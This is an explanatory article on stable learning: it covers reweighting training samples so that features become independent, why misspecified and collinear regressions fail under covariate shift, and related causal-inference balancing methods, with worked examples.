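# Stable learning: reweighting training samples so that input features become independent

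## Why predictions fail when correlations among inputs change

Stable learning is a family of statistical and machine learning methods for making predictions that stay accurate when the data change. Each method weights the training examples so that the input features are uncorrelated or independent in the weighted data, then fits an ordinary model, such as a linear regression, to that data. The weighting is meant to make the model rely less on features whose link to the outcome may differ where or when it is used. Researchers at Tsinghua and Stanford set out the problem in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), borrowing tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions such as treatments.

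*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures of animals in which most of the dogs are in water. Because the visual features of dogs and water occur together, water becomes correlated with the label "dog", and the classifier is prone to errors on dogs on dry land and on cats in water. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture influenced the prediction of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, they found that both the water and the dog influenced it. Dogs look the same on land as in water, and only the features that appear alongside them have changed.

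Newer models have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds ranging from typical to highly unsuitable. Across 35 vision models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the worst-matched backgrounds than on the best-matched ones. With the object painted out, six representative models still chose its correct label from about a thousand options 13.3% of the time on average. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings than of nature, showed the opposite trend. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar reliance on backgrounds in models that answer questions about images.

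Context does provide useful information, however. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy dropped by roughly 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. A classifier that ignores the background therefore loses some accuracy when objects appear in their usual settings.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* presents evidence that models for finding COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on differences in how hospitals and clinics had taken the images. In many of the training sets, all the positive cases came from one source and all the negative cases from another, so any systematic difference between the two sources was perfectly correlated with the diagnosis.

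### Environments, stable variables and unstable variables

Write X for the inputs, which statisticians call covariates and engineers call features, and Y for the outcome to predict. An environment is one joint distribution of X and Y: one hospital, one region, one year. Environments can differ in many ways, and stable learning deals mainly with covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same:

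P_test(X, Y) = P_test(X) · P_train(Y | X)

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics but where the relation between symptoms and disease is the same.

The methods add an assumption about structure. The inputs fall into two groups, stable variables S and unstable variables V. For a photograph of a cat, Kuang and colleagues count ears, noses and whiskers among the stable features; the sofa behind the cat would belong to V. Their 2018 paper requires the whole distribution of Y given S and V to depend on S alone, in the same way in every environment. The follow-up, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, asks only that this hold for the average:

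E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S] = f(S), with the same function f in every environment

Once the stable variables S are known, the other inputs V add nothing to the prediction of the average outcome. V may still be correlated with S, and through S with the outcome, and this correlation can vary between environments. A shift confined to the inputs can therefore upset a prediction, because it can change the outcome given V alone even when the outcome given all the inputs stays the same. The analyst does not know which inputs are stable, but the 2020 paper assumes that the data include every stable variable. Both papers describe the stable variables as causes of the outcome, though the earlier one notes that "structural" is sometimes the better word, and it seems to fit the example of whiskers.

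### The task and how to score it

The analyst has one training set, from one environment, and must produce a predictor for unobserved environments. Most rival approaches use more information. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* that domain adaptation uses partial knowledge of the test data. Invariant learning, which looks for relations that hold across several training environments, needs either labels for each example's environment or enough variety in the training data.

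Kuang and colleagues score a predictor with two numbers. Let m be the number of test environments, and let Error(e) be the prediction error in environment e:

Average_Error = (1/m) · Σ Error(e)

Stability_Error = √[ (1/(m − 1)) · Σ (Error(e) − Average_Error)² ]

Both sums run over all m environments. The first number is the mean error and the second is its standard deviation across environments. In the 2020 paper, Error(e) is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. A good predictor keeps both numbers small, since a predictor with a small standard deviation could still be equally bad in every environment. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) aims for uniformly small error at any data point, a more demanding goal that would bound the error in every environment.

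### Why an irrelevant input gets a coefficient

A regression given both S and V may use V even if V adds nothing once S is known. The usual reason is misspecification, which means that the family of models the analyst fits does not contain the true relation between inputs and outcome. The simplest case is a straight line fitted to a curve.

*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) shows that when the true relation is a curve, the best-fitting line depends on where the inputs fall, so two populations with the same curve but different inputs have different best lines. If the true relation is a line, that line is the best fit wherever the inputs lie, so covariate shift on its own is fairly harmless. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of correctly specified problems, ordinary maximum likelihood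 on the training data is the best possible method up to a constant factor. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) finds that flexible models can also need importance weighting if the true function lies outside the model family.

With several inputs, the missing curvature can end up in the wrong coefficient. Kuang and colleagues split the true function in their 2020 paper into a linear part and a remainder g(S), which the analyst leaves out. If V is correlated with g(S), least squares gives V a coefficient, because V serves as a partial substitute for the missing term. (Strong linear correlation among the inputs can also magnify a small modelling error.)

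### A worked example

Let S be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = S + S², so Y is 0, 0 or 2 respectively. Let V be 1 with probability 0.8 when S is −1 or 1, and with probability 0.2 when S is 0. Otherwise V is −1. V does not affect Y, but it is correlated with whether S is zero.

The analyst fits a linear regression on S and V, with no squared term, to unlimited training data. The calculation needs a few averages.

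- S averages 0 and S² averages 2/3, so Y averages 2/3.
- V averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when S is −1 or 1, and −0.6 when S is 0. Overall it averages (2/3)(0.6) − (1/3)(0.6) = 0.2. Since V² is always 1, the variance of V is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.
- V has the same average at S = 1 as at S = −1, so the covariance of S and V is zero, and least squares can find the two coefficients separately.

The coefficient of S is its covariance with Y divided by its variance. The covariance is the average of S² + S³, which is 2/3. The variance is also 2/3, so the coefficient is 1, which is correct for the linear part.

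For V, the covariance with Y comes entirely from S². It equals the average of V·S² minus the product of the two separate averages: (2/3)(0.6) − (0.2)(2/3) = 0.267. Dividing by 0.96 gives 0.278. The intercept is 2/3 − (0.278)(0.2) = 0.611, and the fitted predictor is

0.611 + S + 0.278·V

In a second environment, the two probabilities are swapped, so V is +1 with probability 0.2 when S is −1 or 1, and with probability 0.8 when S is 0. The rule Y = S + S² stays the same. The prediction error, Y minus the prediction, takes the same four values in both environments, and only their frequencies change.

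| S | V | Error | Squared error | Share of cases in training | Share after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | +1 | 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| −1 or 1 | −1 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| 0 | +1 | −0.889 | 0.790 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.333 | 0.111 | 0.267 | 0.067 |

Weighting each squared error by its share gives a mean squared error of 0.148 in training and 0.457 after the swap. The error roughly triples even though the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way as before.

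By comparison, regression on S alone produces the predictor S + 2/3. Its error is 1/3 when S is −1 or 1 and −2/3 when S is 0, so its mean squared error is (2/3)(1/9) + (1/3)(4/9) = 0.222. The calculation does not involve V, and the result is the same in both environments.

If these are the two test environments, the regression on S and V has root mean squared errors of 0.385 and 0.676, giving an Average_Error of 0.530 and a Stability_Error of 0.206. The predictor S + 2/3 has an Average_Error of 0.471 and a Stability_Error of 0. A predictor that always outputs 2/3 would also have a Stability_Error of 0, but its Average_Error would be 0.943, so Stability_Error alone is not enough to judge a predictor.

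Dropping V increases error in the training environment, where S + 2/3 has one and a half times the mean squared error of the full regression. The full regression would also do better on held-out data from that environment. Whether to drop V depends on how much the relationship between V and S may change. Let q be the probability that V is +1 when S is −1 or 1, and 1 − q the probability when S is 0. The mean squared error of the full regression is then (136 − 125q)/243, which is below 0.222, the error of S + 2/3, as long as q is above 0.656. An analyst confident that q will remain near its training value of 0.8 should keep V.

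Adding S² as a third input would also solve the problem. The regression would recover Y exactly and give V a coefficient of zero, so the swap would not affect its predictions. With one curved input, a plot would reveal the missing term. Berk and colleagues point out that this kind of diagnosis gets steadily harder as the number of inputs grows, and becomes nearly impossible when there are more inputs than observations.

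In this example, S and V are uncorrelated from the start, but the regression still goes wrong because V is related to the size of S, though not to its sign. Removing linear correlation between the two inputs would therefore change nothing. The inputs need to be independent, a stronger condition that rules out any association between them.

### Reweighting without knowing the destination

A sample weight is a non-negative number that sets how much a training example counts in the fit. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a function w(X) of the inputs that averages 1 over the training distribution. Multiplying the training density by w(X) gives the density of the weighted distribution. Because the weight depends only on the inputs, weighting doesn't change the distribution of the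 outcome given the inputs.

Stable learning weights the training samples so that the inputs become independent of one another. This removes the association between V and S² that would otherwise lead a regression to give V a coefficient. The weights are computed from the training inputs alone, whereas ordinary importance weighting requires the test inputs.

Importance weighting, the older technique, gives each training example a weight equal to the density of its inputs in the test environment divided by their density in training. The weighted training error then equals, on average, the error in the test environment. In the usual setting, the analyst has outcomes only for the training data but can use a sample of test inputs to estimate the ratio (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*).

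In the worked example, an analyst who knew the swap was coming would give weight 4 to the cases that become four times as common and weight 1/4 to the rest. The weighted regression would be 0.611 + S − 0.278·V, the same as the earlier regression but with the sign of V's coefficient reversed. Its mean squared error would be 0.148 in the swapped environment, lower than that of S + 2/3, but would rise to 0.457 if conditions returned to those of the training data.

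## How correlated inputs magnify a modelling error

In the example with three values of S, the two inputs had no linear correlation. When inputs are strongly correlated, a much smaller misspecification can do serious damage, and Shen and colleagues show that unlimited data does not prevent it. Their model of the outcome has a linear part, a modelling error b(x) and random noise ε:

Y = β₀ + β·x + b(x) + ε, with |b(x)| ≤ δ for every x

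Here x is the list of inputs and β is the list of their coefficients. The linear part is the same in every environment, but b(x) may change. Because b(x) never exceeds δ in size, an analyst who knew β₀ and β could predict the average outcome to within δ at any point in any environment. The task is therefore to estimate the coefficients accurately.

### The bound on the coefficient error

Suppose the analyst fits least squares to unlimited training data. The noise averages out, so the fitted slopes differ from β only because of b(x). Write x̃ and b̃ for the inputs and the modelling error after subtracting their training averages, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs. The slope error d is what least squares produces when it regresses b̃ on x̃:

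d = Σ⁻¹ E[b̃ x̃]

To see how large d can be, take any vector a of length 1. The component of d along a is the average of b̃ times aᵀΣ⁻¹x̃. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of b̃ is at most δ. That of aᵀΣ⁻¹x̃ is √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a), which is at most 1/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Hence

length of d ≤ δ/γ

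If every x has length at most 1, the error in the intercept is at most δ + δ/γ. Adding the bound of δ/γ on the error in the other coefficients gives the paper's Proposition 1, a total coefficient error of at most 2δ/γ + δ.

The smallest eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs in the direction in which they vary least. When the inputs are nearly collinear, some combination of them hardly varies at all, so γ is close to zero and the bound grows without limit. Sample size does not appear in it. (With finite data, noise adds a further term.)

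### Two inputs with correlation 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99

For two inputs with variance 1 and positive correlation ρ, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The smaller eigenvalue corresponds to the difference between the inputs and gives γ = √(1 − ρ).

A simple modelling error comes close to this upper bound. Let the inputs be normally distributed with mean zero, and let b(x) be +δ when the first input is larger than the second and −δ otherwise. For normal inputs, no other error of size δ or less distorts the slopes more. The slope error is √(2/π) · δ/γ, or about 0.80 δ/γ. The table gives the slope error in multiples of δ, along with the root mean squared gap between the fitted line and the true average outcome.

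| Correlation in training | γ | Bound on slope error | Actual slope error | Prediction error in training | Prediction error if the correlation falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 2.52 | 0.60 | 1.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 7.98 | 0.60 | 7.21 |

The true linear part would have an error of exactly 1, in these units, in every environment. The fitted line always has a smaller error in training. With a training correlation of 0.5, its error is still smaller after the correlation disappears, but with 0.99, it is then seven times that of the true linear part.

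Suppose both true slopes are 1 and δ is 0.1, which is small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of about 2. With a correlation of 0.99, least squares returns slopes of about 1.56 and 0.44. The two inputs are almost equal in the training data, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes the predictions on that data, and least squares shifts the weight even though the fit improves only slightly. The distorted slopes would also fit held-out data from the same environment better than the true slopes.

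Shen and colleagues simulated ten inputs in correlated pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, the absolute errors in the least-squares coefficients totalled 3.24 with 500 training examples and still 3.17 with 10,000. The simulation is a slightly odd illustration of misspecification, though, because its b(x) is a linear function of the inputs, along the direction in which they vary least. Least squares therefore recovers the training relation correctly. The coefficient differences count as errors only because the paper treats b(x) as a part of the relation that may change.

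The problem extends beyond linear models. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, consider any family of functions with a member that is within ε of the truth everywhere. That member has a squared error of at most ε² in the test environment. If the test density is at most C times the training density, least squares can choose a function whose squared error there is almost C·ε², even with infinite data. In their construction, that function's errors all fall in a region that is rare in training and common in the test. Their proposed remedy compares candidate functions in pairs, counting only the points where the two predictions clearly differ. It reduces the error to the order of ε² without reweighting towards independence or using any information about the test data.

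### How V stands in for a missing term

Unlike Shen and colleagues, Kuang and colleagues separate stable inputs S from unstable inputs V. In their 2020 paper, they derive the coefficients that a linear regression gives S and V when it leaves out the remainder g(S). The true coefficient of S is β_S, and that of V is zero.

Take one stable and one unstable input, both with mean zero, and unlimited data. The paper's expressions for the two least-squares coefficients then become

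β̂_V = E[V·g(S)] / E[V²] + (E[V·S] / E[V²]) · (β_S − β̂_S)

β̂_S = β_S + E[S·g(S)] / E[S²] − (E[V·S] / E[S²]) · β̂_V

The correlation between V and g(S) is one source of error in the coefficient of V. There is a second if V and S are correlated, because any error in the coefficient of S then passes to the coefficient of V. Kuang and colleagues therefore want V to be uncorrelated with both S and g(S) in the training data. In the three-valued example, V was correlated with g(S) but not with S.

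Each equation contains the other's unknown. Solving them together, with both variances equal to 1 and ρ for the correlation between S and V, gives

β̂_V = (E[V·g(S)] − ρ·E[S·g(S)]) / (1 − ρ²)

The denominator is the product of the two eigenvalues, so collinearity magnifies the error here too. Suppose V has a covariance of 0.1 with g(S), and S has none. The coefficient of V is 0.10 if S and V are uncorrelated, 0.13 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.53 if it is 0.9. In the last case, the coefficient of S falls by 0.47.

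Correlation between S and V is not always harmful. If the average of V given S is a linear function of S, as it is when the two are jointly normal, the two terms in the numerator cancel and V gets a coefficient of zero, no matter how strong the correlation is. Removing both correlations is sufficient to make V's coefficient zero, but not necessary. An analyst who does not know which inputs are stable cannot check for the cancellation.

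Kuang and colleagues created the harmful kind of association in their simulations by choosing which examples to keep. They generated ten inputs, five of them stable, and an outcome that included the product of three stable inputs. They were then more likely to keep examples in which one unstable input was close to the true value of f(S). The total error in the least-squares coefficients of the unstable inputs was 0.331 with 1,000 examples and 0.338 with 4,000, so extra data again did not reduce the error.

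Removing the two correlations leaves one error in the coefficient of S, E[S·g(S)] / E[S²]. This term is the part of the curve that a straight line in S can fit, and it depends on the distribution of S. A regression that no longer relies on V can therefore still lose accuracy when that distribution changes.

### Why penalties on the coefficients do not cure it

Statisticians have long dealt with collinearity by adding a coefficient penalty to the squared error. The lasso penalises the coefficients' absolute values and sets weak ones to zero, while ridge regression penalises their squares and shrinks them all. Neither method changes the training distribution, so V remains correlated with g(S) and using V still reduces the training error.

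Ridge regression can make a model rely on a spurious feature that least squares would ignore. Let Y equal the core feature S exactly, and let S and the spurious feature V each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Least squares gives S and V coefficients of 1 and 0. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared coefficients changes them to 0.725 and 0.225, because two moderate coefficients incur a smaller penalty than one large one. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses this effect for a correct linear model with normally distributed inputs. Unpenalised least squares learns no spurious correlation on average, while a ridge penalty introduces some. If there is enough data relative to the number of inputs, and the core features are uncorrelated with one another, the penalty that predicts best in the training environment lies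 in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty on held-out training data therefore doesn't prevent this reliance.

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trace a similar bias in classifiers to a squared penalty, which most strongly affects directions with small eigenvalues. They remove the bias by whitening, a linear transformation that makes the inputs uncorrelated with equal variances. Whitening changes the penalty's effect but not the predictions of unpenalised least squares, so it cannot remove the bias in Proposition 1, which arises without any penalty.

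Other penalties target collinearity directly. The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties and tends to give strongly correlated inputs similar coefficients. The IILasso, introduced in *Independently Interpretable Lasso* (Takada, Suzuki and Fujisawa, 2017), instead adds a penalty for using two correlated inputs together. This penalty grows without limit as their correlation approaches 1, so the fit has to drop one of them. The earlier Uncorrelated Lasso has a similar aim, but Takada and colleagues point out that its penalty is smaller when correlated inputs have coefficients of opposite sign. The theory for the IILasso assumes that the linear model is correct, so it offers no guarantee when a term is missing.

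Shen and colleagues argue that such penalties work only if their assumption about the coefficients is right. The lasso needs many coefficients to be zero or negligible, but those in their simulation ranged in size from 0.2 to 1. The Uncorrelated Lasso and IILasso are designed for cases where each correlated group contains one useful input, but in the simulation every input was useful. With a correlation of 0.9 and 1,000 examples, the total coefficient error was between 2.94 and 2.96 for ordinary least squares and all four penalised methods. In the paper's test on house prices, however, the lasso and elastic net clearly beat ordinary least squares, which the researchers attribute to sparser models and lower variance.

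Kuang and colleagues give a different reason. When the lasso drops some stable inputs, those become omitted terms too, and V can then stand in for them as well. In their simulation with 2,000 examples, the Stability_Error was 0.090 for least squares, 0.092 for the lasso and IILasso, and 0.103 for ridge. These differences are small, and the researchers required every penalty to be above zero, so none of the penalized methods could reduce to plain least squares.

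### With a correct model, the bias disappears

If the relation really is linear, δ is zero and so is g(S). Every bias term above vanishes, however strong the correlation.

When the model is correctly specified, collinearity only makes its estimates less precise. For linear regression, the error bound in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* is proportional to the trace of Σ_test·Σ_train⁻¹ divided by the number of examples. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 in the training data and 0 in the test data, the trace is about 100, compared with 2 if the correlation stays the same. Roughly fifty times as much data makes up the difference, but no amount of data removes the bias from a missing term. The same paper proves that when the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice, and a weighted version is optimal in certain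 worst cases.

A good fit in training is weak evidence that the model is correct. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) note in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that almost any curve looks straight over a narrow range of inputs, and that the curvature that a linear model misses may matter only when the range widens.

*On the role of the design phase in a linear regression* (Choi, 2025) finds the same dependence on two factors in regressions that estimate a treatment effect. The bias is at most the degree of misspecification multiplied by the imbalance in background variables between treated and untreated people, so it disappears if either factor is zero. In one example, the treatment works better for people with a certain trait, but the regression omits that interaction. If 90% of treated people and 10% of untreated people have the trait, the regression estimates an effect of 1.5, when the true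 average effect on the treated is 1.9. If the trait is equally common in both groups, the estimate is correct even though the regression still omits the interaction. An analyst can measure the imbalance without looking at the outcomes, but the misspecification depends on the true relation, which the analyst does not know.

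## From balancing treatment groups to balancing every feature

When patients, doctors or companies decide who gets a treatment, the treated and untreated groups usually differ in other variables that affect the outcome, called confounders. This imbalance is the main difficulty in estimating a treatment's effect without an experiment. One standard way to remove the influence of confounders is to weight the sample, and stable learning grew out of this technique.

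The tutorial *Causally Regularized Machine Learning*, by Cui, Kuang and Li, gives the example of a company with an old and a new algorithm for offering customers a financial product. Each algorithm served 1,000 customers, and 50 accepted the offer under the old one and 54 under the new one.

| Customers | Accepted, old algorithm | Accepted, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 4 of 200 (2.0%) |
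| High income | 40 of 600 (6.7%) | 50 of 800 (6.25%) |
| All | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 54 of 1,000 (5.4%) |

The new algorithm did worse with both income groups. Its overall rate is higher only because 80% of its customers had high incomes, compared with 60% for the old one, and richer customers accept more often. (With counts this small, chance could explain all of these differences, so treat the rates as exact.)

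### Weighting by the propensity score

The propensity score is the probability that a person with characteristics x receives the treatment, e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x). Inverse propensity weighting gives each treated person the weight 1/e(x) and each untreated person the weight 1/(1 − e(x)). A treated person whose characteristics make treatment unlikely therefore gets a large weight, because that person has to represent many similar people who were not treated.

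The treatment here is the new algorithm. It served 200 of the 600 low-income customers and 800 of the 1,400 high-income customers, so the propensity scores are 1/3 and 4/7.

| Customers | Weight, old algorithm | Weighted number | Weight, new algorithm | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1.5 | 600 | 3 | 600 |
| High income | 2.33 | 1,400 | 1.75 | 1,400 |

Each weighted group has the same mix of incomes as the full set of 2,000 customers. The weighted acceptance rates are 5.42% for the old algorithm and 4.98% for the new one, so the apparent gain of 0.4 percentage points becomes a loss of 0.44.

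This loss is the causal effect of the new algorithm only if income is the sole confounder. If the new algorithm also served more long-standing customers, and the company kept no record of that, the weights would not remove that bias. The method needs overlap, meaning every kind of person has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. It also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

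With many covariates, the analyst has to estimate the propensity score with a model. Athey, Imbens and Wager (2016) warn in *Approximate Residual Balancing* that small errors in the estimate can have large effects, because the estimate is in the denominator of the weights. If the true score is 0.02 and the model estimates 0.01, a treated person's weight doubles from 50 to 100.

### Solving for the weights directly

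An analyst can also skip the propensity score and search for weights that make the two groups match. To see why this can be easier, suppose the aim is to estimate what would have happened to the treated people without treatment, and that untreated outcomes are a linear function X·β of the covariates. The analyst takes a weighted average of the outcomes of the untreated people, with weights γᵢ that sum to 1. Apart from noise, this average misses its target by

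(X̄_t − Σ γᵢ Xᵢ) · β

where X̄_t is the list of average covariates among the treated. Weights that match the averages remove the bias, even if nobody knows the propensity score. If the outcome also depends on squares or products of covariates, the weights have to match the averages of those as well.

In the financial example, matching the new algorithm's customers means weighting the old algorithm's high-income customers by 4/3 and its low-income customers by 1/2. The propensity score gives the same weights here because the only covariate, income, has two values. With more covariates, many sets of weights may achieve the match, and the methods differ in which set they choose.

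Entropy balancing, which Hainmueller introduced in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (2012), matches the averages exactly and can also match variances and higher moments. Of all the weights that do so, it uses the most even set, meaning the one with the smallest Σ γᵢ log γᵢ. José Zubizarreta's stable balancing weights, from 2015, minimise Σ γᵢ² instead and let each average differ from its target by up to a small tolerance. Athey and colleagues prefer the sum of squares because the variance of the final estimate depends on it directly.

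When there are more covariates than untreated people, an exact match is usually impossible. Approximate residual balancing therefore combines weighting with regression:

1. Find weights that keep both Σ γᵢ² and the largest remaining imbalance small.
2. Fit a penalised linear regression, such as the lasso, to the untreated people.
3. Use the regression to predict the average untreated outcome for the treated group, then add the weighted average of the regression's residuals.

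The regression captures the strong effects, and the weighted residuals pick up the many weak ones that the penalty shrinks away. Athey and colleagues prove that the error is at most

(largest imbalance) × (sum of absolute coefficient errors) + noise

If no covariate is out of balance by more than 0.05 and the coefficient errors total 0.4, the bias is at most 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Choi's bound for regressions was a similar product of imbalance and model error. The result for approximate residual balancing assumes that the outcome is linear in the covariates, which can include squares and products.

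### Doses instead of groups

Many treatments are doses, such as the power setting of a ventilator, so there aren't two groups to match. *Independence weights for causal inference with continuous treatments* (Huling, Greifer and Chen, 2021) shows that weights should instead make the dose independent of the covariates. The paper splits the error of a weighted dose–response estimate into several terms. The term that causes confounding bias depends on the gap between the weighted joint distribution of dose and covariates and the product of their separate distributions. The gap is zero if the weights achieve this independence and leave the separate distributions unchanged.

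The method in *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* reliably removes linear correlations between the dose and the covariates, but a curved relationship can remain. Huling and colleagues instead minimise a measure built on distance covariance. For every pair of patients, it compares how far apart their covariates are with how far apart their doses are. If patients with similar covariates tend to get similar doses, the doses and covariates are dependent. Two other terms penalise weights that change the overall distribution of doses or covariates. The complete measure is a quadratic function of the weights, so standard software can minimise it.

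The researchers tested the independence weights on smoking data from 9,368 people, keeping the real smoking levels and covariates but simulating the outcomes so that they knew the true dose-response curve. With samples of 3,200, the average absolute bias was 11.2 without weights, 9.0 with entropy balancing of the covariate averages, and 2.8 with the independence weights. Weights from a propensity model that assumed normally distributed doses gave a bias of 22.6, about twice the bias without weights.

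They also weighted the records of 4,933 intensive-care patients to make ventilator power independent of 73 covariates. The weights reduced the dependence measure from 21.0 to 0.22, while entropy balancing reduced it to 1.09. The independence weights were certain to score lower because they are chosen to minimise this measure, but they did so without losing precision relative to entropy balancing. Their effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative, was 2,232, compared with 2,185 for entropy balancing.

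Of these methods, independence weights are the closest to stable learning, but they make only one variable, the dose, independent of the covariates. The covariates remain as strongly related to one another as before.

### Every feature takes a turn as the treatment

In a prediction problem, no input is designated as the treatment. Cui and colleagues describe a model of cancer survival trained at a city hospital where richer patients live longer, then used at a university hospital where survival has little to do with income. Income might be one of dozens of inputs, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which inputs' links to survival won't hold at another hospital.

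Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, respond by treating every feature as the treatment in turn, with all the other features as its confounders. Separate weights for each feature would mean p × n weights for p features and n examples, so they look for a single set of n weights that balances all the features at once. For features that are either 0 or 1, they minimise the global balancing loss:

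L(w) = Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} ( A_w[X_k | X_j = 1] − A_w[X_k | X_j = 0] )²

Here A_w is a weighted average. Each term measures how much more common feature k is among examples that have feature j than among those that lack it.

Suppose the features are "dog" and "water", and 40% of the training pictures have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a dog, and 10% have only water. Water appears in 80% of the pictures with a dog and 20% of those without, a difference of 0.6. The difference is also 0.6 when we compare how often dogs appear in pictures with and without water, so the loss is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Giving each picture in the two common groups a weight of 0.625 and each picture in the two rare groups a weight of 2.5 makes all four groups equally frequent, and the loss drops to zero.

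The same method works for any number of binary features. Kuang and colleagues proved in 2018 that if every combination of feature values x occurs, weights proportional to 1/P(x), where P(x) is the probability of x, reduce the loss to zero and make all the features independent. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so real training sets usually lack most of them.

But the loss can also be zero when the features are not independent. Each difference in the formula is the weighted covariance of two features divided by the variance of one of them, so the loss only measures relationships between pairs. (For continuous features, later methods penalise the covariances themselves.)

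Let S₁ and S₂ be independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let Y = S₁·S₂. Let V be 1 in 90% of cases where exactly one coin shows 1, and in 10% of the other cases. V is independent of each coin separately, but not of the two together. The loss is already zero with equal weights, so an algorithm that minimises it need not change them. Yet a linear regression on all three features gives V a coefficient of −0.4, because V helps approximate the product S₁·S₂, which the regression omits. Weights proportional to 1/P(x) would remove this coefficient, but would give the rare combinations nine times the weight of the common ones.

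Kuang and colleagues note that an analyst can add products of features to the loss. Including S₁·S₂ would reveal its link with V. But the analyst would have to leave out the terms that compare a product with its own factors, because no useful weights could make a product independent of its factors.

### Causally regularized logistic regression

The algorithm of Shen and colleagues combines the balancing loss with logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. It minimises

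Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(β) + λ · L(w) + penalties

where ℓᵢ(β) is the prediction loss on example i and λ sets the importance of balance. The penalties keep the weights from becoming too uneven or shrinking to zero, and keep the coefficients β small. The algorithm alternates between improving β with the weights fixed and improving the weights with β fixed.

Because the weights and the model are fitted jointly, the algorithm can lower the total by taking weight away from examples that the current model predicts badly. Two examples with the same inputs but different outcomes can therefore get different weights, so the weighting can change the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. The independence proof concerns the fixed weights 1/P(x), so it does not show how much this matters in practice.

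For the main test, the researchers took photographs of ten categories from a large public collection and divided each category into five contexts. Dogs, for example, appeared on grass, on beaches, in cars, by the sea and in snow. They trained on three contexts, with 66% of the training pictures from one and 17% from each of the other two. They used the fourth context to choose settings and the fifth for testing. They used hand-designed visual features as inputs instead of features from a neural network, because a network trained from scratch would have needed more pictures and pretraining would already have covered almost every context.

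The balanced regression had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten categories. For dogs it reached 72.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary logistic regression and 58.6% for the best competing method. That gain was unusually large. The median gain over logistic regression was 2.8 points, and for bridges the balanced regression was 2.7 points worse. Gains tended to be larger in categories where the training and test pictures differed more, and they differed most for dogs. Each category had only one test context, so an unusual context could strongly affect its result.

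A comparison across four collections of office objects suggests that balancing was not always the main source of improvement. When trained on one collection and tested on another, plain logistic regression averaged 81.0%. The balanced version, which also includes a lasso penalty, averaged 89.5%, but logistic regression with the lasso penalty alone reached 88.8%. In the photograph test, adding the lasso penalty generally made logistic regression worse, so the penalty cannot explain the gains there.

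### Deep global balancing regression

Kuang and colleagues add an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the inputs into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and approximately reconstructs the inputs from it. Each original feature is still used in turn as the treatment, but the weights now balance the embedding of the other features instead of the features themselves. The logistic regression also takes the embedding as its input, so it can represent curved relationships and interactions between features. The algorithm trains the autoencoder, weights and regression together.

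Fewer features are easier to balance, and the researchers argue that this makes extreme weights less likely. But they proved independence only for the original features. An embedding discards some information, so balancing it doesn't necessarily balance all the features that went into it.

The prediction error also has an upper bound when balance is imperfect. For each combination of feature values, there is a gap between its weighted frequency and the frequency it would have if the features were independent. The bound grows in proportion to the sum of these gaps. It applies to a version of the algorithm that stops updating the weights before the final fit.

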